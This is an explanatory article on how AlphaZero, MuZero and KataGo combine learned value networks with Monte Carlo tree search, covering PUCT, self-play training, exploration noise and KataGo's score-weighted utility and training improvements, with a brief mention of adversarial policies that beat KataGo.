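# Learned value networks and explicit search in AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo

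## What are these programs, and what does a reader need to know first?

AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo are computer programs that play board games at a level no human can match. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built the first two. David Wu, at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo. It plays only Go, and its code is public.

AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo share a basic design. When a game ends, the rules determine who has won, and a programmer can represent that result as a number. Before the game ends, a neural network trained on games the program played against itself estimates the result. To choose a move, the program searches through possible continuations from the current position and uses the network's estimates for the positions it reaches.

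The objective of such a program is partly written and partly learned. The written part is exact, but in the middle of a game of Go the search almost never reaches a finished game, so the learned part usually determines the move, and it can be wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, at superhuman settings, in more than 97% of games.

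Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the idea of splitting a game program into a search and an evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue still used this split when it beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People wrote and tuned the evaluation by hand in those older programs, whereas the newer programs learn it.

### Game trees, minimax and value

A game tree has the current position at its root, a branch for every legal move, a further branch for every reply, and so on down to the finished games. In the small example below, White moves, Black replies, and the game ends. The numbers are White's results: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss.

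```
           White to move
          /             \
      move A           move B
      /    \           /    \
    +1      -1        0      0
```

If White plays A, a competent Black picks the reply on the right and White loses, so A is worth −1 to White regardless of the value of the other branch. Move B is worth 0, so White plays B and the whole tree is worth 0. This is the minimax value, the result when both sides play as well as possible. We find it by taking the smallest number wherever Black chooses and the largest wherever White does.

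A policy gives each legal move a probability. A value function gives each position its expected result, which depends on how the players choose their moves. For example, say a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Move A wins if Black replies wrongly and loses if Black replies correctly, while move B draws. If Black picks a reply by tossing a coin, both moves are worth 0, but A is worth +0.5 and is the better choice against a Black who replies wrongly three times out of four. AlphaZero's network learns from the results of games the program plays against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) defines the network's output v as an estimate of the expected outcome z from position s, or v ≈ E[z | s]. If the program always played perfectly, this expected outcome would be the minimax value,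 the result when both sides play perfectly. Nobody can compute perfect play in Go, so the two may differ.

Now suppose the search has to stop at the four positions at the bottom of the tree, even though the games are not finished. These positions are called leaves, and a network scores each one. Say it gives +0.6 and +0.2 to the two leaves under A, and 0 to both leaves under B. Minimax now prefers A, because A's worst leaf scores +0.2 and B's scores 0. If the +0.2 leaf is actually lost for White, then White has given up a draw because the network misjudged that leaf, even though every step of the search was correct.

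AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) rather than taking minimums and maximums directly. MCTS grows the tree one position at a time and averages the evaluations below each move. It chooses where to look next with a formula called PUCT, which sends most of the visits to moves that look good for the side whose turn it is. In the first tree above, the visits below A would pile up on Black's winning reply, and A's average would sink toward −1. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) note in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that this kind of search converges asymptotically to the minimax value in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Asymptotic convergence requires unlimited visits, which no program has.

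### Why the search needs an estimate at all

Wang and colleagues put the number of possible states in Go at about 10^172, a figure from Victor Allis's 1994 thesis. It matches the number of ways to mark each of the board's 361 points as black, white or empty, which is 3^361, or about 1.74 × 10^172 according to MathWorld's *Go*. Many of those arrangements are illegal, though this makes no practical difference. Tromp, in *The Number of Legal Go Positions*, counted the legal ones exactly and got a 171-digit number, roughly 1.2% of the total.

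A good search ignores most positions, so a large number of them does not by itself defeat it. The number of move sequences is perhaps more informative. A game of Go commonly lasts a couple of hundred moves, and MathWorld lists 47,046,243 ways to play the first three or fewer. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. The deepest search that Wang and colleagues gave KataGo used ten million visits per move, less than a quarter of that number.

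*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pairing of policy and value networks that makes the problem manageable. In AlphaGo, the ancestor of these programs, the policy network narrowed the search to a few plausible moves at each turn, and the value network let the search stop long before the end of the game. The search reaches finished positions mostly late in a game, when the outcome is often already settled, and AlphaZero scores those positions by the rules instead of using the network.

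### Reward, value and utility

People often say that such a program "maximises reward". The phrase runs together quantities that come apart in practice.

A reward is a number that the program receives from its environment. In Atari games, rewards arrive throughout play as points. For board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues use only the final result, treated as a reward of −1, 0 or +1 at the last step.

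Value is a forecast of rewards still to come. With u for the reward at each step and γ for a discount on later ones, Schrittwieser and colleagues write the value at time t as

v ≈ E[u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + …].

In board games γ is 1 and every reward but the last is zero, so the sum reduces to the expected final result. A chess position with a 30% chance of a win, 60% of a draw and 10% of a loss has a value of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go and had no draws, estimated the probability of winning instead. A value can be exact, as in the small tree above, but in these programs it is nearly always the output of a network.

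Utility is the number that the search averages and compares to choose between moves. In AlphaZero, the utility of a leaf is its value. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo's search as averaging "predicted utility", and a designer can include more in that number than the chance of winning, such as a preference for winning by more points. In the middle of a game there is usually no reward, so the search uses utilities computed from learned estimates.

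### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid, with Black first. Stones never move once placed, but they can be removed from the board. Of the several rule sets, programmers favour the one by John Tromp and Bill Taylor. *The game of Go* sets out their rules in ten numbered lines, and DeepMind used them to score AlphaZero's training games.

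**Liberties and capture.** Stones of one colour that connect along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones from the board. A player who fills the last liberty of their own group without capturing anything commits suicide and removes that group instead. The Tromp-Taylor rules allow suicide, but many other rule sets do not.

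**Life and death.** An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and a stone played into the first eye has no liberties and is captured at once. A group that cannot make two eyes or otherwise escape capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. A seki is a stand-off in which neither side has two eyes and whoever moves first loses stones, so both leave the area alone.

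Deciding whether a group is alive usually requires a judgement about future play. However, an algorithm can verify that a group is what KataGo's published rules call pass-alive, meaning that the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn. Most groups in the middle of a game are not pass-alive. The attack that beats KataGo targets one of these, a large ring-shaped group that the program fails to rescue in time.

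A **ko** is a position in which one player can capture a single stone and the other can immediately capture the capturing stone. Without a further rule, they could repeat these captures forever. The Tromp-Taylor rules prevent this with superko, which bans any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. A player who wants to retake the ko has to play elsewhere first, ideally making a threat that the opponent must answer, so a fight in one corner can depend on stones in the opposite one.

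**Ending and scoring.** A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side gets one point for each of its stones on the board and one for each empty point that only its colour can reach. White also receives a fixed bonus, the komi, to make up for moving second. It is typically 7.5 points, and the half point rules out ties.

Tromp-Taylor scoring counts every stone still on the board, including dead ones. *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a teaching note from the University of Alberta, gives an example on a board two points high and three wide. Black holds both points of the middle column, and White has one dead stone in the left column. If both players pass, Black scores four points, two for the stones and two for the empty points on the right. White scores one point for its stone. The remaining empty point touches both colours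 and counts for nobody, so Black wins by 3. If Black had first captured the white stone, or the players had agreed to remove it, Black would own all six points and win by 6.

Human players nearly always settle which stones are dead by agreement, but programs playing each other don't discuss it. KataGo's version of the rules removes stones stranded inside the opponent's pass-alive area, while all other stones stay on the board and count. A program that passes while dead enemy stones remain in its territory can therefore lose a game that two humans would have agreed it had won. Wang and colleagues found an opponent that beat KataGo this way when KataGo played without search. KataGo had trained under these rules and was using them in the match, so a mismatch between human and computer rules doesn't explain the loss.

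### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and then Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo judged positions by combining a value network with rollouts, in which a fast and fairly crude policy played the game to the end so that the result could be scored under the rules.

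In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It used no human games, merged the two networks into one and dropped rollouts, which had been the only routine way a mid-game evaluation used the actual score of a finished game. After three days of training, it still won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

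DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017 and published it in full a year later. The program applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in the full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game chess match against the leading program, Stockfish.

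David Wu released KataGo in 2019. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go, and had used about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo's code and trained networks are public, so outside researchers have been able to run adversarial attacks on it, which they could not easily do with DeepMind's programs.

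MuZero appeared as a preprint in November 2019 and in *Nature* in December 2020. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without using the rules of the game inside its search. It also learned 57 Atari games.

The programs differ in how much their makers supplied:

| Program | Learned | Supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Policy, from human games and then self-play; value, from self-play results | Rules and scoring; human game records; extra input features |
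| AlphaGo Zero | Policy and value in one network, from self-play | Rules and scoring; the symmetries of the Go board |
| AlphaZero | The same | Rules and scoring; a cap on game length; the typical number of legal moves |
| KataGo | The same, plus predictions of the score and of who will own each point | Rules and scoring, in many variants; Go-specific input features |
| MuZero | Policy, value, rewards, and a model of what each move leads to | Legal moves in the current position only; actual results of games played |

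## How does AlphaZero turn a learned estimate into a move?

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy prior) and a number v that estimates the final result. The program then runs several hundred passes of tree search from the current position and plays the move that received the most visits, rather than simply the one with the highest prior. The visit counts also become training data for the next version of the network.

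### One pass through the tree

For every move a in every position s of the tree, the program stores four numbers. P(s, a) is the policy prior. N(s, a) is the number of passes through the move so far. W(s, a) is the sum of the evaluations from those passes, and Q(s, a) is their average, W/N. All except the prior start at zero.

A pass starts at the current position and works downwards. At each position already in the tree, it follows the move with the highest PUCT score. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues give the formula that AlphaZero also uses:

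score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) measures how well the move has done so far, from the point of view of the side to move. The rest is an exploration bonus, proportional to the prior, so the search initially favors moves to which the network gives a high probability. Σ_b N(s, b) is the total number of visits to all legal moves b from s, so a move's bonus grows slowly while the search visits other moves. Dividing by 1 + N(s, a) shrinks the bonus each time the search visits the move itself.

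The constant c_puct sets how much weight exploration gets relative to a move's average value, and designers choose it by trial. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) uses 1.5 for a chess program trained on eight graphics processors. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) uses 3 for two smaller games.

When the pass reaches a leaf where the game is over, the search uses the true result as the leaf's value. Otherwise, it uses the network's estimate v. The network also supplies priors for the moves from that new position, so later passes can go deeper.

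The program then carries the leaf's number back up the path. At each step it adds one to N and adds the number to W, reversing the sign each time because a good result for White is bad for Black. Suppose one of White's moves has three visits and an average of 0.30, and a new pass through it ends at a leaf valued at 0.40 for White. The total W rises from 0.9 to 1.3, and the average becomes 1.3 / 4 = 0.325.

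A true game result counts the same in this average as a network estimate. If a move has ten visits averaging 0.30 and the eleventh pass ends in a checkmate worth +1, the average rises only to 4 / 11, or about 0.36. It approaches +1 only if later passes keep ending in wins.

In match play, AlphaZero chooses the move with the most visits after the last pass. This is usually also the move with the highest average evaluation, but a high visit count is harder to get by luck than a high average, which can come from two or three lucky evaluations. The program keeps the part of the tree below the chosen move for its next search and discards the rest.

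### How a winning move can go unexplored

Take a position with two legal moves, A and B, and set c_puct to 1.1. Suppose that the numbers after 100 visits are these:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 90 | 0.60 | 1.1 × 0.95 × 10 / 91 ≈ 0.11 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.05 | 10 | 0.30 | 1.1 × 0.05 × 10 / 11 = 0.05 | 0.35 |

The search visits A next. If neither average changes, it keeps choosing A until B's bonus rises slightly above 0.30, about six times its current value, because B's average is 0.30 lower. Until B is visited again, its bonus grows only with the square root of the total visit count, so a sixfold increase takes about forty times as many visits. B's eleventh visit therefore comes after about 4,000 visits in total, whereas AlphaZero's training searches stopped at 800.

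Suppose that B wins by force, but the network undervalues the positions just after it, and the search needs 30 visits below B to reach a position where the win is obvious. If B's average stays at 0.30 until then, the search needs about 28,000 visits in total to make those 30. With these averages, B's visit count is roughly 0.18 times the square root of the total, so in a search of a million visits, about 180 would go to B.

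A fresh search would be slow to give B the ten visits shown in the table, because AlphaGo Zero treats an unvisited move as having an average of 0. If A's average stays at 0.60, B gets its first visit only after about 155 visits to A.

B's low prior matters as much as its low value here. If both priors were 0.5, B would score 0.80 against A's 0.66 and would get the next visit. An ignored move's bonus grows without limit, so PUCT never rules a move out permanently, and an unlimited search would eventually find the win.

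### The training loop

Training begins with random network weights. The program plays against itself, using the same network and search for both sides, and stores each position s with two labels. The policy label π is the share of visits that each move received at the root. The value label z is the result of that game for the player to move at s. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

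l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the estimate v and the actual result. The second is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network's move probabilities p equal the visit shares π, so the policy learns to imitate the search. The third penalises large weights, and its constant c is unrelated to c_puct. The updated network then plays the next games, and its somewhat better priors and values guide the search.

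AlphaGo Zero tested each new network in 400 games against the current best one and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always plays with the latest weights.

This loop can reinforce a misjudgement. If the search in the example ran to 800 visits, B would get 10 of them, or 1.25%. Training would then lower B's prior from 5% towards 1.25%, and the next search of that position would visit B even less.

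The rules of the game determine the value label, with some exceptions. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned self-play games once the search's evaluation fell below a threshold, so the learned estimate sometimes decided the label. To limit the resulting errors, Silver and colleagues had the program play 10% of games to the end regardless, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games the program could have won.

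Very long games raise a similar problem. AlphaZero scored overlong chess games as draws, whereas Braun runs one last search and uses the resulting estimate as the label.

### What the value network learns to predict

The squared error in the loss determines what v means. If a position has an uncertain result z, the average penalty for an estimate v is

E[(z − v)²] = Var(z) + (E[z] − v)²

Nothing the network outputs can change the variance of z, so the best estimate is v = E[z], the average result.

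The value network learns to predict the average result of the program's own games. Suppose White has exactly one winning move in some position, and the program plays it and wins in one game out of ten but loses the other nine. The average result is −0.8, so a well-trained value network will output about −0.8. That accurately predicts the program's results, but the minimax value is +1 because White can force a win.

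The network can also overestimate a position. If Black has a winning reply that the program never plays as Black, White keeps winning the self-play games, and the network learns a value near +1 for White in a position that is lost for White. An opponent who knows the reply can exploit this.

The game results used as training labels also don't come from the program at its best. AlphaGo Zero trained on its most recent 500,000 games, played in rounds of 25,000, so the labels reflect play by networks from up to twenty rounds. Self-play also includes deliberate randomness that match play leaves out.

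Boige and colleagues measured the distance between AlphaZero's values and the minimax values in Connect Four and in Hex on a 7×7 board, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Exact solvers exist for both. They trained AlphaZero alongside a simpler program that has no tree search and uses a one-step minimax calculation as its value label:

y(s) = max_a [R(s, a) − V(f(s, a))]

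Here R(s, a) is the reward if move a ends the game, f(s, a) is the position after the move, and V is the network's current estimate of that position's value. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. The formula omits a discount factor. Both programs had the same network body and the same number of training positions and updates.

AlphaZero's values were further from the minimax values than the simpler program's in both games. Raising AlphaZero's search from 32 to 512 simulations per move reduced the error but did not close the gap. When Boige and colleagues used the simpler program's values in AlphaZero's search and kept AlphaZero's policy, the search made fewer errors against a perfect opponent at every budget they tried.

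This fits the idea that AlphaZero learns the value of its own imperfect play, since more search improves that play and brings the results closer to minimax. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The simpler program chose a random move 30% of the time during training, so it learned from a different range of positions, and its labels did not depend on the luck of a single game. Boige and colleagues also did not test chess or 19×19 Go.

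Better value estimates did not always lead to better play. The simpler program, which looked one move ahead, beat AlphaZero with 512 simulations at Hex but narrowly lost to it at Connect Four.

### When search improves on the network

In practice search adds a great deal of strength. AlphaGo Zero's raw network, playing its highest-probability move, had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program with five seconds per move had 5,185. On this scale a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Braun measured the same effect in chess at several budgets, in matches against Stockfish:

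| Searches per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The first 100 searches gain about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 gains 137.

The theoretical reason to expect an improvement is policy improvement, an old argument from reinforcement learning that does not require minimax values. Suppose the values correctly predict the result the program would get from each position if it kept playing as it does now. If the program picks the move with the highest value once and then plays as before, it can expect to do at least as well as with its old choice. Training on the better moves produces a new player with new values, and the process can repeat.

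The search needs value estimates that are accurate for the program's own play. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) state in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are "sufficiently accurate under the current policy". The estimates have to be accurate at the positions the search examines, many of which never occur in an actual game. If the network overrates the positions after a bad move, the search visits that move too often, and the policy then learns to imitate those visits.

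In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues argue that averaging evaluations over a large subtree tends to cancel out the network's errors, whereas a minimax search passes the biggest error up to the root. But averaging does not remove an error shared by every position in the subtree.

The improvement is also relative to the program's own earlier play. A program can keep improving against its earlier versions and still misjudge a kind of position, if neither side in self-play exploits the error.

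### Exploration noise

If the program always followed its priors, it would rarely find out that a low-prior move is good. During self-play it therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root:

P(s, a) = (1 − ε) p_a + ε η_a

AlphaGo Zero set ε to 0.25. The η_a are random shares that sum to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. AlphaZero chooses that distribution's parameter based on the typical number of legal moves, using 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. A small parameter concentrates the noise on a few moves at a time.

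Noise can make the search visit move B from the earlier example sooner. If B receives half of the noise, its prior rises from 0.05 to 0.1625, and its next visit comes after about 450 total visits instead of 4,000, which is within the 800 visits of a training search. But the noise applies only at the root, so the search can still give too few visits to a low-prior move two turns later, even if the winning line depends on it.

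A second source of variety is the choice of move. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero picked moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, and after that it always played the most visited one. Trudeau and Bowling saw the effect of such a cut-off when they plotted the number of different positions that AlphaZero visited at each depth of Connect Four. The slope of the curve decreased abruptly at move 10, where their version stopped sampling.

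More randomness would reach more positions, but it would also weaken the play, and the value network learns from the results of that play.

### One result per game

Every position in a self-play game gets its own policy label, but all of them share one value label, the game's result. In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games and trained on about 1.4 billion sampled positions, so it used each game's result about 290 times on average.

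The shared label is also noisy. If White plays well for 150 moves and then loses because of one random move, every earlier position from that game is labeled a loss for White. This noise averages out over enough games, but a rare kind of position may not appear in enough of them.

Trudeau and Bowling's remedy, Go-Exploit, saves positions from earlier games or search trees and starts many of the new self-play games from them. These games are shorter, so the program finishes more of them for the same number of training positions. In 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit completed at least 147 games per learning step, against about 75 for AlphaZero. Its values predicted the results of its own games better, and it won 64% to 67% of its games against AlphaZero at the end of training. The method changes the number of game results, the range of positions and the amount of randomness at once, so it is hard to say how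 much each contributed.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, found that Go-Exploit's advantage fades late in training. Their explanation is that it picks its starting positions uniformly, and by then the program already handles most of them well. They choose positions by "regret" instead. For a position at time t in a game that ends at time T with result z, the regret is

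R(s_t) = 1/(T − t) · Σ_{i=t}^{T} (V(s_i) − z)²

where V(s_i) is the search's value for the move it chose at step i. High regret means that the program's evaluations from that point on were far from the eventual result. Because most positions have almost none, an extra part of the network learns to rank positions by regret, and half of the self-play games start from a small store of high-ranking ones.

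Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, training with regret gained an average of 77 Elo points over AlphaZero and 89 over Go-Exploit. Another test started from a strong 9×9 Go network that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. Forty more rounds of training with regret raised its win rate to 78.2%, while ordinary AlphaZero training left it at 70.2%.

The average regret of the stored positions also fell over time, from 0.655 to 0.296 in 9×9 Go. Some of the drop is probably due to chance, because the program selects positions with high scores, and those scores often depend on a single game.

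Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2025) address the noisy labels more directly in *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*. Their program branches a game at uncertain positions, plays on from the search's runner-up moves, and averages the results over the branches. Ten variations per game worked best. They report that the method improved sample efficiency by 58.5% early in training on 9×9 Go and by 47.3% late in training on 19×19 Go.

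Some evidence supports the choice of runner-up moves. Cheng and colleagues found that when a deeper search changed the best move, the new one was among the top three runners-up 79% of the time. About a fifth of the new best moves were further down the list, where moves get few visits. The 79% figure also cannot account for good moves that the deeper search missed too.

Braun combines several of these ideas. About half of the self-play games start from archived positions with unexplored alternatives, and each value label includes a small share of the search's estimate. This makes the label less dependent on the result of one game, but it also trains the network partly on its own predictions. Braun did not separately measure how either choice affects playing strength.

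All of these methods still take their results from games the program plays against itself, which limits the errors they can find. Suppose the network wrongly rates a group of White stones as safe, and the program, playing Black, never attacks it. White wins, as the network predicted, so the position's regret is close to zero and a regret-based method would not prioritize returning to it.

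## What does KataGo's search maximise?

KataGo grows its search tree much as AlphaZero does and uses the same PUCT rule to pick moves to explore. But instead of averaging only estimates of the game's result, as AlphaZero does, it averages a utility that combines the result with a smaller term for the final score. In an unfinished game, the network has to predict both the result and the score.

### A win, plus a little for the margin

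Wu gives a finished game with a final lead of x points (negative for a loss) the utility

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, b is the width of the board and c sets how much the score matters. Wu began KataGo's main training run with c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. The reference point x₀ is the final score the network predicts for the current position, and the program resets it at the start of every search. The second term is zero if the game ends exactly as predicted, while a better or worse score adds or subtracts at most c.

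With c at 0.4, every win is worth more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6, so no margin makes a loss better than a win. But the search compares averages over uncertain outcomes, so it can accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for more points.

Say the network predicts that White will win by 10 points on a full-size board, and White has two candidate moves:

| Move | Chance of winning | Predicted lead | Win term | Score term | Utility |
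|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 6 | 0.96 | −0.053 | 0.907 |
| B | 96% | 14 | 0.92 | +0.053 | 0.973 |

KataGo's search maximises a combination of winning chance and score, so it would keep eight points that a program rewarded only for winning would give up to make the win slightly safer. Near the predicted score, one point counts about as much as 0.67 percentage points of winning chance.

The table treats each predicted lead as exact. KataGo's network also predicts the spread of the final score, and the search averages the score term over a normal distribution with the predicted mean and spread. Spreads of 3 points for A and 8 for B would roughly fit the winning chances above, and they change the utilities by less than 0.01.

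A program that maximises only its chance of winning may give up points that don't affect the result. When it is far ahead, its moves are therefore a poor guide to what each move is worth in points. When it is far behind, it estimates a similarly low chance of winning for nearly all of its moves, which is a problem in handicap games, where the stronger player starts at a disadvantage. Wu added the score term to make KataGo better at handicap games and more useful to people analysing their own games.

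### Why the score term levels off

The arctangent is nearly a straight line close to zero and flattens further out. On a full-size board with c at 0.4, it gives these values:

| Points above the predicted score | Score term |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.207 |
| 40 | 0.287 |
| 100 | 0.352 |

If the score term were linear, a 5% chance of gaining 100 points would be worth as much as a certain gain of 5. Because the term is curved, the certain gain is worth 0.066 and the 5% chance only 0.018. The same holds for losses, so a remote chance of losing a huge group does not stop the program from choosing an otherwise good move.

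Resetting x₀ keeps the search on the steep part of the curve. If x₀ stayed at zero, an extra point would be worth about an eleventh as much to a player leading by 60 points as in an even game.

Because of the reset, the same final score can also have different utilities in different searches. A 10-point win has a utility of 1.00 if the network predicted a 10-point win at the root, but 0.88 if it predicted a 20-point win. The value of a finished game therefore depends partly on the network's forecast, whereas in AlphaZero it depends only on the rules, though the forecast can't turn a win into a loss.

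Wu describes a losing position in the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*. A quiet move leads to a predictable loss by about 4 points. A complicated move occasionally wins but loses by 20 points on average. A program rewarded only for winning would choose the complicated move, however small its chance of winning. With the constants above and a predicted loss of 20 points, the quiet move gets a score term of about 0.18, so KataGo would choose the complicated move only if it won at least roughly 9% of the time.

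A user who saw "20 points behind" in that position might not realise that 4 extra points would make the game even. Wu therefore replaced the score KataGo displays but kept the old average inside the utility, so the lead on the screen is not quite the number the search uses.

### Learning who owns each point

AlphaZero's value network learns from one noisy number per game, the result. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and which player owns each point on the board at the end.

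Suppose White loses because a group in one corner dies. The result shows that the network's evaluation was too high, but not which part of the board caused the error. The ownership labels show a large error in that corner and small ones elsewhere, so training can adjust the features responsible after fewer games. All the outputs share most of the network, so features that help predict ownership can also be used to estimate the chance of winning.

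Wu computes the ownership loss as a cross-entropy at each point, multiplied by 1.5/b² and summed over the board, so the whole board has the same weight, 1.5, as the prediction of the winner. For the score, the network outputs a probability for every possible final margin. One loss term depends on the probability given to the actual margin, and another penalises probability placed far from that margin more than probability placed near it.

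Wu advises predicting the parts of a target as well as the target itself whenever the target consists of separate events. Go suits this well because, under area scoring, the final score is a sum over the points of the board, adjusted by komi, and the winner depends only on the sign of that score.

The extra labels still come from self-play, so they help the network learn faster from mistakes that show up in those games, but they contain no information about attacks that never occur there.

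In one respect, KataGo's labels depend less on its own estimates than AlphaGo Zero's labels do, because KataGo never resigns a self-play game. Instead, when one side looks lost, it shortens the search and records fewer of those positions. An exception is a small set of side branches, started from 2.5% of positions, in which KataGo tries an alternative move. Most of these stop after a move or so and use the search's estimate of the winning chance as the label.

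### Getting more out of each game

**Playout cap randomisation** addresses a conflict between training the policy and training the value estimate. The policy improves only if the search is long enough for its move choices to differ from the policy's, and Wu cites informal work suggesting that the best length is near AlphaZero's 800 playouts per move. The value estimate benefits more from having more finished games, even if the play is slightly worse. KataGo therefore ran a full search on a random quarter of its turns and a quick one on the rest. Full searches were limited to 600 nodes and quick ones to 100 at first, and these limits later rose to 1,000 and 200. Only the full searches produced training positions.

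**Forced playouts** help a move that looks bad at first. During self-play, once a move at the root has received a visit, KataGo guarantees it at least

n_forced = √(2 · P · N)

visits, where P is its prior after adding noise and N is the total number of visits so far. In the earlier example, noise raised the prior of the neglected move B to 0.1625. After 800 visits this rule guarantees it 16 of them. Most such moves really are bad, so KataGo removes the extra visits from the policy label unless the search found the move to be good. The policy then doesn't learn to imitate exploration that turned up nothing.

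KataGo also gives unvisited moves a better starting value than AlphaGo Zero, which uses zero. Except at self-play roots with added noise, KataGo uses the average value of the current position minus a small penalty. In the same example without noise, B would get its first visit after about 42 visits to A instead of 155.

Global pooling lets distant parts of the board affect each other. A convolutional network computes each point's features from its neighbours, so it has trouble connecting a ko in one corner to a threat in another. At a few layers, KataGo takes the average and maximum of some features over the whole board and feeds them back to every point.

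Wu measured what each change contributed by leaving it out of a training run of about two days. The slowdown in the table below is how many times as much computation the reduced program needed as the full one to reach the same strength:

| Left out | Elo | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,329 | – |
| Forced playouts and removal of the extra visits | 1,276 | 1.25× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30× |
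| Playout cap randomisation | 1,242 | 1.37× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55× |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60× |
| Ownership and score targets | 1,139 | 1.65× |

Leaving out the ownership and score targets hurt most. Wu warns that the factors are approximate and would probably differ in a longer run.

### What the training cost

KataGo's main run used an average of about 27 V100 graphics processors for 19 days, or 1.4 processor-years. ELF OpenGo used 2,000 of the same processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years, about fifty times as much. Wu got a similar ratio by counting network evaluations and adjusting for network size.

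KataGo then beat ELF in three 400-game matches, winning 239 games in the match with equal playouts and 246 and 254 in the two with equal time. These results put KataGo 69 to 96 Elo points ahead, with a margin of error of about 36 points.

The six slowdown factors in the table multiply to about 9, well short of fifty. Multiplying them assumes that the changes work independently, and some may matter more in longer runs. Other reductions in compute probably contributed too. KataGo started with a small network and moved to larger ones as it improved, reaching ELF's size only after 7.5 days. ELF also used 1,600 playouts for every move of self-play.

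### Correcting the network during the search

The changes described so far improve the network or its training data. Later versions of KataGo also adjust the network's estimates during the search, using two methods that account for possible errors in those estimates.

**Subtree value bias correction** addresses network errors that recur across the search tree. Suppose the network overrates White's position whenever a certain shape appears in a corner. Thousands of positions in the tree may contain that shape, since moves elsewhere can be played before or after it, and an ordinary search has to correct the error separately in each one.

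For each position n that the search has explored further, KataGo compares the network's estimate v(n) with the average of what the search found below it:

error(n) = v(n) − Σ_c N(c)Q(c) / Σ_c N(c)

The sum is over the positions c one move later, with N their visits and Q their average utilities, all from the same player's point of view. KataGo groups positions in which the latest move created the same local pattern, and averages the errors in each group B:

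bias(B) = Σ_{n∈B} w(n) · error(n) / Σ_{n∈B} w(n)

The weight w(n) grows with the number of visits below n. The search then replaces the network's estimate v(n) with v(n) − λ · bias(B), where λ is a fraction, so that it subtracts only part of the bias. If three equally weighted positions with the same pattern have errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the bias is 0.20. With λ at one half, the search would lower the estimate for a new position with that pattern from 0.50 to 0.40.

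The method spreads a correction that the search has already found. If the network overrates a position and also overrates everything the search reaches below it, the measured error is close to zero and the method makes almost no correction. The method also needs a local pattern to tell positions apart. According to KataGo's October 2025 release notes, *Experimental Eval Cache, Bugfixes*, the program no longer applies the correction after passes because a pass doesn't create such a pattern.

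The release notes in KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!* estimate that the correction adds 20 to 50 Elo points in searches of several thousand playouts. Between otherwise equal players, that means winning 53% to 57% of games. This is a useful gain in ordinary play, but we can infer little from it about rare positions that the network misjudges badly.

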